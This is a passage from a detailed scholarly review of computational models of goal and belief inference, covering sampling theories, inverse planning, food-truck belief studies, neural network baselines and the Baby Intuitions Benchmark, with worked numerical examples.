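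Chandra and colleagues place the earlier model of cookie crumbs at the computational level and hope that their own is a first step towards the algorithmic level. They reason that people infer goals quickly, even in puzzles they have never seen, and that considering every possible path would take far too much computation. A program that samples a few paths needs little computation and gives answers like people's, so people may do something similar. They state this conclusion cautiously and cite research on sampling in other kinds of judgement to support it.

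### When is one sample enough?

They cite *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014), which examines how many samples a sensible person would draw if each one took time. Suppose someone has to choose between two answers, and the better one has a 70% chance of being right. An ideal observer always picks it and is right 70% of the time. A sampling observer draws answers at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and goes with the majority. This observer is right 58% of the time with one sample, 61% with three and 63% with five.

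If the better answer is equally likely to have any probability from 50% to 100%, their formula gives these averages:

| Samples drawn | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None (a random guess) | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 71% |
| Unlimited | 75% |

The first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. If a sample takes a tenth as long as acting on the decision, and wrong answers carry no penalty, then drawing one sample yields about 0.61 correct decisions in the time one action takes, compared with 0.54 for three samples and 0.50 for random guessing. Vul and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that acting takes about ten times as long as sampling, because an experimental trial lasts a few seconds and thinking of a hypothesis might take a few hundred milliseconds, but they admit this is speculation. With up to 32 possible answers, one sample is still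 best over a wide range of sampling times. When samples are very quick, the best number can rise to 75.

Vul and colleagues also looked for signs that people draw more samples when more is at stake. In a standard prediction game, one option pays off more often than the other, and people tend to choose each option about as often as it pays. Someone who based every choice on one sample would do the same. Across 25 such studies, people chose the better option more consistently when they could gain more money by doing so (correlation 0.61, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). This fits the theory, but the number of samples was calculated from how consistent the choices were, so anything else that makes people more careful when the stakes are higher would produce the same correlation.

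Better evidence comes from an earlier experiment in which more than 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories and then sorted seven more. For each object, the proportion of people choosing a category closely matched the prediction of a Bayesian model that averages over all possible sorting rules. But each person's seven answers looked as if they came from one or a few rules, and different people used different rules. The individual answers therefore gave evidence about how people chose that was missing from the averages.

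The theory applies less directly to goal inference than the citation suggests. For Vul and colleagues, a sample is an independent draw from the correct posterior. They explicitly distinguish this from the weighted samples of importance sampling and particle filters, which the goal inference models use. They also limit their claim to choices and guesses. In most goal inference experiments, people instead judge how likely something is, and Vul and colleagues think people may use many more samples or the whole distribution for such judgements.

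### Two cases from memory

Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, drew a less flattering conclusion from small samples. They reanalysed a study in which Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people, for example, to predict the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 35 minutes. The median answers closely matched the predictions of a Bayesian model that used real statistics on things such as baking times, poems and films.

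Mozer and colleagues replaced this model with simulated people who each recall two cases, discard any that are too short to be relevant, and report the shortest one left. If none are left, they add 30% to the current value. This crude method fitted the medians better than the Bayesian model did on six of the eight topics. It failed badly on life spans, predicting that someone aged 96 would live to nearly 125. Reducing the 30% to 3% for that topic fixed the problem.

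Each topic had at least 126 participants, so the accuracy could have come from combining the answers of many poorly informed people. Mozer and colleagues wrote that they would have seen the sampling model as a version of the Bayesian one if the data had required 20 samples per person, but that two samples made it a different theory. Vul and colleagues replied that drawing very few samples can still be a sensible way to approximate Bayesian inference.

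The dispute is partly about what counts as "Bayesian" and partly about what people know. The two theories fit the same medians, but one assumes that each person can draw from the correct posterior, which takes a good deal of knowledge about cakes, while the other assumes that each person remembers two cakes.

### How averages conceal the number of samples

Suppose the correct probability that an agent wants the blue gem is 0.7. Each of 200 people draws one sample and answers "blue" or "not blue", so nobody reports a probability near 0.7. But the proportion who answer "blue" will typically be within about 0.03 of 0.7, because the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032. A single run of a program that draws ten samples is typically off by √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) = 0.145. The crowd's proportion is therefore typically more accurate than the program's estimate, although each person drew a tenth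 as many samples as the program.

If each person drew ten samples instead of one, the error of the crowd's average would fall from 0.03 to 0.01. That change would be hard to detect among people's mistakes and differences of opinion. A model could therefore closely match the average of 200 people whether each person drew one sample, ten or a thousand.

The open-ended model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues behaves in the same way. With the faster planner, its average accuracy was almost the same with two samples as with 50, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.218 with two samples and 0.049 with 50.

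Averages can show that people use few samples if doing so causes a bias, as it does against hard-to-guess words like "chump". The fact that people guess "chump" late is therefore better evidence that they consider few hypotheses than a high overall score is. But a person might also consider dozens of words and come to "chump" last.

Models can also match people without sampling, as Ying and colleagues' exact model did in the puzzles with a helper robot. A strong correlation from a ten-sample model isn't evidence that people use few samples if exact inference would do just as well on the same scenes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did compare sampling with exact inference on the same scenes, and two samples did better by only about 0.04 in IoU.

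### Sample counts and real costs

The numbers of samples in models that researchers describe as matching people range from two to hundreds of thousands:

| Study | What one sample is | Number of samples | Reported match with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) | A guessed word and a plan for spelling it | At most 2 kept after each action | IoU of 0.35 |
| Chandra and colleagues (2023) | A journey through the observed state | 10 per goal, or 30 for three gems | "Strong correlations" |
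| Alanqary and colleagues (2021) | A goal and a plan, updated after each action | 100 per goal, or 300 for three gems and 500 for five words | Correlations of 0.88 and 0.89 |
| Lopez-Brau and colleagues (2022) | A simulated journey that may miss the observed square | About 333,000 per goal | Correlation of 0.94 |
| Ying and colleagues (2023) | None | None | Correlation of 0.965 |

People can't be using all of these sample counts in such similar tasks. Most are settings that the researchers found convenient or sufficient for their programs. Of the studies in the table, only the one by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues varied the count to see which number matched people best, and the differences it found were tiny.

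The counts also represent different amounts of calculation, since a journey takes much more in the snapshot model than in the crumbs model. The work grows in proportion to the number of goals. At ten journeys per goal, the method of Chandra and colleagues would need 5,000 journeys for a list of 500 words. They suggest sampling the goals as well, which would avoid this.

The number of samples is a poor guide to how much computation the model does. In Block Words, the two-sample model took 0.08 seconds per action with a simple search and 0.32 seconds with A* search and more frequent planning. Going from two samples to 50 multiplied the time by only 12. The program also has to check each new word against all the agent's earlier moves, so a guess near the end of an animation takes more computation than one near the beginning.

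Much of the work happens before the program draws any samples. Two samples were enough in Block Words only when the guessing program was good at choosing which letters to complete. A person who needs only two guesses must also know a lot about words and about what can be inferred from the agent's moves. Vul and colleagues similarly say that producing one good sample may take a long series of ordinary calculations.

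A model that needs few samples may still require more computation than people can do. Vul and colleagues cite critics who argue that even approximate Bayesian inference can be intractable in large problems. Drawing few samples answers these critics only if the model can also find good samples with little computation. A fairer comparison would count each model's basic operations, such as the states its planner examines, and test whether that total predicts how long people take or how hard they find a scene.

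### Asking the same person twice

The spread of answers depends on the number of samples, so it is a better test than the average. The two-sample model matched the variance between participants in Block Words, but differences in vocabulary could also have produced that variance. Showing one person the same scene twice would remove most of this ambiguity. If the correct probability is 0.7 and a person answers from a single fresh sample each time, the two answers will agree 58% of the time. Someone who calculates exactly and makes no slips will give the same answer both times.

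Shah and colleagues' study of block building had almost the right design for testing this. Each participant judged nine goal puzzles and then nine copies with the same arrangement in different colours, which made the repetition harder to notice. But they excluded 23 people for answering the copies inconsistently. Some were probably careless, but people who rely on very few samples should be inconsistent too, so the exclusions may have removed the participants who mattered most for testing the sampling hypothesis.

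People may also reuse their samples, which would make them look too consistent. Vul and colleagues report that two guesses by the same person are less alike when more time passes between them or when the person has a poorer working memory. This suggests that the similarity comes partly from remembering the first guess, rather than only from fixed beliefs.

*Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on this kind of variation outside goal inference and argues that much of the variation comes from sampling. When people estimate the same probability repeatedly, their answers vary most around 50% and least near 0% and 100%. Estimates would show the same pattern if people drew k random samples and reported the proportion that favoured an outcome, since the standard deviation of that proportion is √(p(1 − p)/k). With ten samples, that is 0.16 at a probability of 0.5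 and 0.09 at 0.9. If people also judge goals by sampling, their judgements should vary most in ambiguous scenes. Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern between people, whose ratings varied more without the spoken request (standard deviation 0.188) than with it (0.150). But that may also be because people differ more in how they interpret an ambiguous scene.

Successive errors also depend on each other. In one experiment that Sanborn and colleagues describe, people tried to press a key every three seconds, 1,000 times in a row. Their timing drifted, with many small changes and a few very large ones. Sanborn and colleagues explain this with local sampling, in which the mind starts from one hypothesis, makes a small random change to it and decides whether to keep the change. In a price prediction task, a version with several such searches running at once fitted most participants better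 than models without sampling did.

This is evidence for sampling in general, but for a different algorithm from the ones in the goal inference studies. Chandra and colleagues' program draws each journey independently, so it doesn't explain why one answer would resemble the last.

Judgements might also be noisy because people make a random error at each step of an otherwise exact calculation, or pick a different rule of thumb each time. Sanborn and colleagues acknowledge that simple sampling came third in one comparison of models of noise in perception. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* describes another account, in which people hold consistent probabilities but noise distorts the answers they give. This account can reproduce some of the classic errors that sampling theories also explain.

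Research on causal reasoning has gone further in testing sampling models against the variability of people's judgements. *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* describes a model in which people think of a limited number of concrete cases one after another. An earlier version predicted average judgements well, and researchers extended it to explain how much people's judgements vary. A similar test of the snapshot model would be useful.

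### Changing the order of the evidence

In the corridor with gem A on the left and gem B on the right, one agent steps left, right, right, and another steps right, right, left. With β at 1, exact inference gives gem B a probability of 88% in both cases, because the agents take the same steps in a different order.

A program with very few hypotheses can give very different answers when the same steps come in a different order. Suppose it starts with one hypothesis for each gem, redraws both after every step in proportion to their probabilities, and never adds new ones. If the first step is left, there is a 78% chance that both hypotheses become gem A, after which the program can never return to B. On average, it gives gem B a probability of 22% after left, right, right, but 94% after right, right, left.

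Observers with few hypotheses should stick to what the first move suggested, while observers who forget old moves should be swayed by the latest ones, so the direction of the effect helps tell them apart. In the garden-path scenario of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, people did hold on to early guesses such as "atom", as the two-sample model did. Showing people the same moves in different orders would be a cleaner test, because the result wouldn't depend on which words are familiar. It still wouldn't prove that people sample, since they might stick to a first impression for other reasons.

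### Time pressure and the number of goals

If people draw samples one at a time, hurrying them should leave them with fewer, so their answers should vary more and depend more on their first guess. Sanborn and colleagues cite evidence that people's choices become less predictable when they are also doing a second task. The goal inference experiments described so far didn't include a second task or a tight time limit. The response times that Shah and colleagues measured fit a process in which people keep sampling until one answer is clearly ahead, but would also fit most other theories, because easy questions usually take less time.

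Varying the number of goals would be more revealing. Chandra and colleagues' method samples a fixed number of journeys for each gem, so going from four gems to eight doubles the number of journeys. In Vul and colleagues' theory, the best number of samples grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so each doubling of the options adds roughly the same amount of time. Response times in simple choice tasks often follow this logarithmic pattern, which psychologists call Hick's law. If response times in gem puzzles did too, people would probably not be sampling a fixed number of journeys for each gem, unless they sampled for several gems at once.

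Even a good match in response times might not show which procedure people use. *The samplr package*, software for modelling people as samplers, includes several algorithms and reviews examples in which such models reproduce human patterns in estimates, choices, confidence and response times. With several algorithms to choose from, a match is weak evidence for any one of them unless researchers pick it before they see the data.

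### Watching the procedure more directly

In their 2023 paper, Chandra and colleagues proposed future work that would track people's eye movements to compare their strategies with the algorithm's. The idea has some promise because the rival procedures start in different places. Someone who traces the agent's journey backwards might look first at the agent and then at the squares it could have come from, while someone who simulates journeys forwards, as in the crumbs model, might look first at the doors. But people can imagine a path without looking along it, and a glance at a gem doesn't show how likely they think it is to be the goal.

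Spicer, Li and colleagues (2026) raised a similar objection to eye-tracking in research on decisions in *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies*, and asked people to produce samples openly. In two experiments, 52 and 51 participants saw pairs of monetary gambles. For two minutes per pair, they typed outcomes as if someone were playing the gambles over and over, then chose the gamble they preferred.

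People produced rare outcomes too often and common ones not often enough, although not in their first responses. They also avoided repeating the outcome they had just given. They tended to choose the gamble for which they had typed better outcomes, which suggests that the typed outcomes were related to how they decided. But the task may have changed their thinking. People asked to imitate a random draw may avoid repetition because it doesn't look random, even if their private thoughts repeat constantly.

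If people's imagined goals are biased in the same way, they aren't drawing the independent samples from the correct posterior that the theory of Vul and colleagues assumes. The path-drawing experiment with cookie crumbs came close to testing this, but one drawing per room can't show what a person would have imagined next. Asking for several paths in the same room would show whether a person's second and third ideas are independent of the first, similar to it, or deliberately different from it.

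## Does agreement on these tasks show a human-like theory of mind?

Even if people do infer goals by imagining a few plans, the puzzles test only part of theory of mind. In Doors, Keys and Gems and in Block Words, the agent and the observer can both see the whole scene. The agent knows how the keys or blocks work and never has a false belief about where something is. Researchers usually write the same rules into the model by hand, and even LIRAS needs instructions that state them. Ying and colleagues count this as a limitation, because people can often work out unstated rules from common sense, for instance that nobody can walk through a building.

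In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) point out that experimenters also decide which actions are possible and what each one costs. In everyday life, observers have to work out what else a person could have done. If two people share a burrito, an observer may guess that they are close, but should be less sure if the food truck had only one burrito left.

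With these simplifications, a model needn't represent the agent's beliefs because, as Ying and colleagues explain, the beliefs of an agent that sees everything always match the world. Most of the models described so far leave beliefs out, so their close agreement with people on these puzzles is no evidence that they could work out what someone believes.

### Explaining an action without beliefs

In *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003), the psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra argued that babies can make sense of actions without attributing beliefs to anyone. An observer taking what they call the teleological stance relates an action, the end it leads to, and the obstacles in the way, all of which are out in the world. The action makes sense if it is an efficient way to reach that end, given the obstacles. An observer who knows any two of the three can infer the third.

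Suppose an agent in a gem puzzle fetches a key. A teleological explanation is that a locked door stands between the agent and the blue gem. A mentalistic explanation is that the agent wants the blue gem and believes the door is locked. As long as the door really is locked, both explanations lead to the same judgement about the goal.

When an agent is wrong about something, an observer's judgement of its goal depends on whether the observer considers the agent's beliefs. Suppose the blue gem is on the left and the yellow gem is on the right, and someone swaps them while the agent is behind a wall. The agent comes out and walks left. An observer who considers only the real positions will conclude that it wants the yellow gem. An observer who considers what the agent has seen will conclude that it wants the blue one.

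The mathematics shows the same thing. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, give this formula for an observer who reasons about beliefs:

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | percepts, old beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old beliefs, desires, situation)

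Percepts are what the agent sees. If the agent sees everything and the observer knows this, the agent's beliefs can only be the true ones, and the formula shrinks to

P(desires | action) ∝ P(action | situation, desires) × P(desires)

This is the formula for the corridor and the gem puzzles, where the agent's only desire is for one particular gem. It contains an action, an end and a situation, which are the three parts of the teleological stance. Someone whose judgements fit it may be attributing true beliefs to the agent or no beliefs at all.

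The animations of mistakes are a partial exception. When an agent wastes its only key, people still think it wants the red gem, even though its action isn't an efficient way to get it. They seem to be attributing a plan that wouldn't work, and such a plan can exist only in the agent's mind. But people might give the same answer by using a cruder rule, that an agent opening a door wants something behind it. We also can't tell from goal judgements whether people think the agent planned badly or falsely believed it could use the key twice.

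Butterfill and Apperly's *minimal theory of mind* is one position between these two. *Interacting Timescales in Perspective-Taking* summarises their proposal that people track simple relations, such as the one between an agent and the goal of its action, which lets them follow what others believe without fully representing beliefs as beliefs. If that is right, even success on a false-belief task wouldn't prove that an observer has the full adult concept of belief.

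### Four kinds of goal inference

Uchiyama (2026), in *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment*, sorts the ways of inferring a goal from someone's behaviour by whether the observer has to imagine something that isn't the case, and whether the goal is one the observer already knows about.

| | Among known goals | Beyond known goals |
|---|---|---|
| Without imagining alternatives | Goal attribution | Action imitation |
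| Imagining alternatives | Theory of mind | "Theory of environment" |

Goal attribution links an action to a familiar goal. In this scheme, theory of mind covers cases where this fails because the agent is acting on a false belief. In imitation, the observer treats the action itself as the goal and copies it. "Theory of environment" is Uchiyama's term for inferring something the observer didn't know about how the world works. For example, someone who has never heard of a postal service sees a person drop an envelope into a box and walk off. No familiar goal explains this, whatever the person believes, so the observer may wonder what the box does.

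Based on what people need to do to solve them, the gem puzzles belong under goal attribution, because the gems are known and the agent has no false beliefs. But Uchiyama lists inverse reinforcement learning, a close relative of inverse planning, as a common approximation of theory of mind. Both methods involve imagining alternatives, since they calculate what the agent would have done with a different goal. A model can therefore use a method from the lower row on a task that people could solve with one from the upper row, and its judgements could still match theirs.

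Uchiyama's paper is a short proposal with no experiment, so its typology is useful mainly for showing what researchers haven't tested. All the puzzles fall in the left-hand column, including the open-ended version of Block Words, where every goal is an English word.

### Inferring beliefs from a walk to lunch

Defenders of inverse planning can reply that the method also works for beliefs, as long as the model includes them. The main evidence is the 2017 food-truck study by Baker and colleagues, on which Chandra and colleagues based one of their snapshots. A building hides the far parking spot from a student looking for lunch, but not from the observer. In the best-known scene, the student walks past the Korean truck, sees the Lebanese one in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. People infer that the student wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find it in the far spot. The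 Mexican truck isn't in the scene, so no account based on efficient paths to visible objects would predict this answer.

To reach it, an observer has to infer the belief and the desire together. Suppose, ignoring Lebanese food, that walking round the building takes 2 points of effort. The student either likes Mexican food 10 points more than Korean or doesn't prefer it at all, and is either hopeful, with a 60% expectation that the Mexican truck is there, or doubtful, with a 10% expectation. Going to look is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 points to a hopeful student who prefers Mexican food, −1 to a doubtful student who prefers it, and −2 to anyone who doesn't. With β at 1, these students go with probabilities of 0.98, 0.27 and 0.12. If all four combinations of taste and belief were equally likely at first, seeing the student go raises the probability of a taste for Mexican food from 50% to 84%,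 and the probability that the student was hopeful from 50% to 74%. If the observer assumed that the student already knew the truck was missing, the walk would be equally pointless for every student, and the observer could learn nothing about taste from it.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched scenes of this kind and rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had originally believed was in the far spot. The second experiment tested whether the model could make a kind of inference it wasn't designed for. In it, 176 people saw the paths of someone looking for the best open food cart. Participants knew the person's preferences but couldn't see the carts, and rated how likely each of six arrangements of the carts was.

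Baker and colleagues compared the full model with two lesioned models and with a rule based on motion cues, such as whether the student moved towards a truck. They repeatedly fitted each model to some of the scenes and tested it on the rest. The table shows the median correlations with people's average ratings:

| Model | What the student likes | What the student believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
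| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model in which the student knows everything can't represent false beliefs, so it was bound to fail on judgements about beliefs. It also did worse on judgements about what the student likes, which is more informative. Adults' judgements about desires in these scenes evidently depend on what they think the student knew, and a purely teleological account can't explain that.

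The belief ratings are weaker evidence, since the motion cues predicted them almost exactly as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues note that the cue rule's predictions mostly fall into two clusters, so its high correlation comes from separating two groups of scenes, and it misses the differences within each. But the full model has a similar weakness with desires. The scenes come in seven basic types, and after controlling for type, the model's predictions for individual scenes had no detectable relationship with people's desire ratings (partial correlation 0.07). The researchers also left five of the 78 scenes out of the analysis because the student's behaviour in them made no sense for a rational agent, although people's reactions to such behaviour would have been a good test of the assumption of rationality.

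Another limitation is that the experimenters supply the possible beliefs. Everyone knows that the only possibilities for the far spot are a Lebanese truck, a Mexican truck or nothing. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) makes this a general criticism of Bayesian models, which are usually given a person's possible states of knowledge, whereas an observer would have to work them out. Similarly, an observer has to think of "chump" before judging how likely it is. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* also describes the model as successful at least in constrained settings with few possible beliefs and desires.

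LIRAS gives the reply some further support. It used the same inference program for the food-truck scenes as for the gem puzzles, and its results correlated at 0.80 with people's belief ratings, compared with 0.52 for OpenAI's o3. One method can therefore handle both puzzles with known gems and scenes with false beliefs, although LIRAS built a new model of the agent for each task from instructions that named the relevant beliefs.

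### Could a model without minds agree as well?

Agreement with people would be poor evidence that a system represents goals or beliefs if a system that represents neither matched people just as closely. Malik and Isik (2023), in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, built such a system and compared it with inverse planning. They used 500 short videos in which two simple shapes push objects and sometimes help or obstruct each other. After exclusions, 308 online participants judged whether each pair was friendly, neutral or adversarial.

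Their neural network, SocialGNN, represents each frame as a graph whose nodes are the shapes and objects, with properties such as position and speed. A line joins any two that are touching. The network combines the graphs over time and outputs one of the three labels. It has no planner and never predicts what a shape will do next. The inverse planning model, SIMPLE, generates possible goals and relationships, simulates the movements they would produce, and selects the relationship whose simulated movements best match the video.

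When Malik and Isik trained the network on 300 videos and tested it on 100 similar ones, it predicted people's most common answer better than inverse planning did. Inverse planning did better on another 100 videos with new layouts and goals, but needed thousands of times as much computing power.

The researchers also checked whether pairs of videos that people rated differently also differed for each model. The differences correlated at 0.47 for the network and 0.25 for inverse planning on the similar videos, and at 0.51 for both on the new ones. Each model explained something about people's ratings that the other didn't. On the new videos, the correlations were still 0.34 for the network and 0.33 for inverse planning after controlling for the other model. Malik and Isik conclude that people probably combine visual and mentalistic strategies.

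The comparison was uneven because the network was trained on people's ratings and the inverse planning model wasn't. Those ratings often differed from the goals the simulator had given the shapes. When the goals were neutral, people still called about two thirds of the videos friendly or adversarial. A network trained on the ratings can learn this tendency, but a model designed to infer the actual goals may not reproduce it. The participants also judged relationships, which may be easier to see directly than a goal such as reaching a gem behind two doors. So the study shows that agreement on a social judgement needn't come from reasoning about minds, but it doesn't show that a visual network could replace planning in the gem puzzles.

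In *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, the same group (Malik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later looked for the two kinds of processing in the brain by scanning 25 adults while they watched some of these videos. Both models matched activity in a region involved in seeing interactions and in a region involved in thinking about minds, and each explained some activity that the other didn't. The researchers had expected the network to match the first region and inverse planning to match the second. In an exploratory analysis, the network's match rose early in the video and then declined, while inverse planning's match grew steadily. This difference in timing was clear in the first region but only borderline in the second (p = 0.06). It would fit a quick visual impression followed by slower reasoning.

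Chen and colleagues included a competing cue-based model in their study of everyday stories. It uses close physical contact as a direct sign of a close relationship and leaves out how much people want the food and how much effort the alternatives would take. It therefore cannot explain why sharing a burrito should be weaker evidence of closeness when there is only one left. Scenes where the reason for an action changes but the cue stays the same are a better test than scenes where both point to the same answer.

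### Infants and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Infants are a useful comparison because they have had little time to learn cues and can't yet follow verbal instructions. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) introduced animations suitable for both infants and machines, in which simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. The viewer watches eight videos of an agent behaving consistently, then an expected and an unexpected ending. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them, and researchers can calculate a similar surprise score for a machine.

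Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the animations to 11-month-olds over Zoom. In the main experiment, between 47 and 49 infants saw each task:

| What would be surprising | Did infants look longer at it? |
|---|---|
| The agent goes to a new object after the two objects swap places | Yes (p = 0.049) |
| An efficient agent takes its old detour when nothing blocks the direct path | Yes (p = 0.008) |
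| An inefficient agent stays inefficient in a new layout | No clear difference (p = 0.12) |
| The familiar agent, rather than a new one, changes its choice of object | No; if anything, the reverse (p = 0.07) |
| The agent changes its choice although it can still reach the old object | No (p = 0.89) |
| The agent fetches a key it no longer needs | No (p = 0.85) |

Infants also succeeded on the first two tasks in a smaller, earlier experiment. These tasks fit the teleological stance most directly, since they concern actions directed at objects and efficient routes around obstacles. Stojnić and colleagues also conclude that infants expect previously inefficient agents to become efficient, because they found no significant difference between the two efficiency tasks. That is weak evidence that the infants treated the tasks alike. The animations may explain some of the failures. For instance,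 the key was unfamiliar, whereas infants in earlier studies understood the use of tools they already knew.

The researchers then tested three neural networks that had learned from thousands of similar videos. The networks' pattern of surprise looked little like the infants'. Their errors, measured against infants' average reactions, were between 0.30 and 0.49. A dummy model that never registers surprise had an error of 0.14, because the infants' average reactions were small. Since the dummy model has no understanding of agents, a low error on this measure can't be evidence of understanding.

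Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) took the inverse planning approach in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*. Their model infers each agent's preferences and efficiency from the first eight videos. Suppose the model starts with no preference between a blue and a red object, represented as one imaginary choice of each, and the agent then chooses blue eight times. The probability that it will choose blue again is now (8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.9. If the agent then goes to the red object, the goal probabilities shift by a total variation distance of 0.9, which counts as a big surprise in the model. If the agent goes to the blue one, they shift by only 0.1. For an unfamiliar agent, either shift would be 0.5.

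The model correctly judged which ending was more plausible in 96% to 99.7% of cases across the five main groups of tasks. On preferences, it scored 99.7%, compared with 26% to 48% for the neural networks. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it the exact positions of the agents and objects, while the networks worked from video. They also compared its answers with the benchmark's labels rather than with infants' looking times. It scored above 98% on the three tasks at the bottom of the table, where the infants showed no sign of the expected reaction. So either the model is much better at these tasks than 11-month-olds are, or the animations failed to reveal what the infants knew. Either way, the high score doesn't show that the model resembles an infant.

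This "theory of mind" includes goals, preferences and efficiency but not beliefs, which aren't needed because the agents in the benchmark can see the whole grid. For the same reason, the benchmark can't settle whether infants attribute mental states or only expect efficient action.

Later neural networks have done better. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, combined a graph network with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and improved on the best neural-network results in three of the five groups of tasks. Hein and Diepold, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, found that a video transformer matched infants more closely than earlier networks had, but an analysis of its errors gave them reasons for doubt. Results on this benchmark can therefore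 improve without an explicit model of goals.

### Tests that would support a stronger claim

Researchers who study language models disagree about similar evidence. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025), Hu, Sosa and Ullman trace much of the disagreement to the unsettled question of whether a model should match people's behaviour or the computations behind it. The gem puzzles provide evidence about behaviour. In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer and colleagues distinguish predicting what another agent will do from adapting to it, and find that models can be good at predicting but poor at adapting. Most goal inference studies collect only judgements, but the study of the robot assistant CLIPS also compared the model's choices of how to help with people's.

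A direct test of belief reasoning would be to swap two gems, sometimes without the agent seeing, while keeping the model's settings fixed. In a corridor with β at 1, a single step towards the blue gem's original position should put the probability that the agent wants the blue gem at 88% if it missed the swap and 12% if it saw it. If the observer thinks the agent had an even chance of seeing the swap, the probability should be 50%. Researchers could vary what the agent could have seen and check whether people's judgements change across this range as the model's do. They could also train a visual network on ordinary gem scenes and give it the same test. If the network kept choosing the gem now in that position, while people and the planning model accounted for whether the agent had seen the swap, agreement between people and the planning model would be much better evidence of reasoning about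 beliefs.

Another test, of what Uchiyama calls theory of environment, would hide a rule from the observer. LIRAS can adapt when told that keys open doors of a different colour. A person who sees an agent walk past a blue key, pick up a red one and open a blue door with it might work out the rule without being told, and use it to interpret the agent's next move. A model with fixed rules would have to treat the agent's behaviour as a mistake.

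People also learn about individuals. *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) summarises a talk in which the psychologist Geoff Bird called for researchers to abandon inadequate tests and described generalising a person's traits from one context to another as the core of theory of mind. Most gem and word experiments treat each agent as a stranger. Researchers could instead show the same agent wasting keys in several mazes and then building a word from blocks. If people expected this agent to make more planning mistakes than a careful one when it builds the word, a human-like model should too.

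## Does agreeing with observers mean knowing what the agent wants?

A model of goal inference can be designed to match what onlookers think or to find the agent's actual goal. In their paper on snapshots, Chandra and colleagues designed their method to model people's intuitions about goals, and they contrast it with an earlier method for recovering behaviour that a robot can use. By their standard, a model succeeds if it matches the participants' judgements, even on a scene where every participant picks the wrong gem.

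### When people and models are wrong together

In one of the garden-path scenes that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made for Block Words, people and the two-sample model both mistakenly favored "atom" and "custom", so at that point the model agreed with people but was wrong about the agent's goal.

Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, created animations by working backwards from what an audience would infer. A cartoon robot and a walking cube of cheese share a kitchen, where each may want to reach a certain tile. The robot may also want to help or hinder the cheese. In half of the animations, both characters simply planned well for the goals they had. In the other half, a program searched for movements that would make an inverse planning model confident about how the robot felt towards the cheese. The researchers asked 98 people what the robot was doing:

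| The robot's attitude to the cheese | Viewers who recognised it when the characters planned well | Viewers who recognised it when the program chose the movements |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 6% | 73% |
| Hindering | 29% | 62% |
| Indifferent | 75% | 73% |

The 6% is striking because the robot's plans in those animations did take the cheese's interests into account. In the example the researchers print, the cheese gets to its tile without help, so the robot goes to a tile of its own. The inverse planning model can't tell whether this robot is helpful or indifferent. The robot's movements gave the model and the viewers almost no evidence either way, so neither reasoned badly.

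In another experiment, the evidence was deliberately misleading. A hopping figure shaped like a desk lamp dragged a box uphill, and the program adjusted the figure's movements until the model inferred that a light box was heavy. When 35 people compared pairs of these animations, they judged this box heavier than an equally light one 95.7% of the time, and heavier than a box five times its weight 68.6% of the time. The question was about weight rather than goals, but the same method should work for goals too. A model that makes the same inferences as an audience can be used to predict what will mislead them, but it will make the same mistakes when given that evidence.

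### More accurate but less like people

In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured both accuracy and agreement with people. Three quarters of the way through each path, their program SIPS ranked the true goal first in 74% of the Doors, Keys and Gems problems and 91% of the Block Words problems. The table compares SIPS with the inverse reinforcement learning baseline that had advance information about the paths:

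| Measure | SIPS | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gems: true goal ranked first | 74% | 80% |
| Gems: average probability given to the true goal | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Words: true goal ranked first | 91% | 96% |
| Words: average probability given to the true goal | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Gems: correlation with people in the pilot study | 0.89 | 0.51 |

The baseline ranks the right goal first slightly more often than SIPS does, but its judgements match people's much less closely. The comparison is rough, because the pilot used a different set of paths and a different noise setting for the baseline. Which program is more accurate also depends on the measure. The baseline usually ranks the right goal first without giving it a high probability, while SIPS gives its top goal a high probability. An assistant deciding whether to step in would need both a best guess and a measure of how far to trust it.

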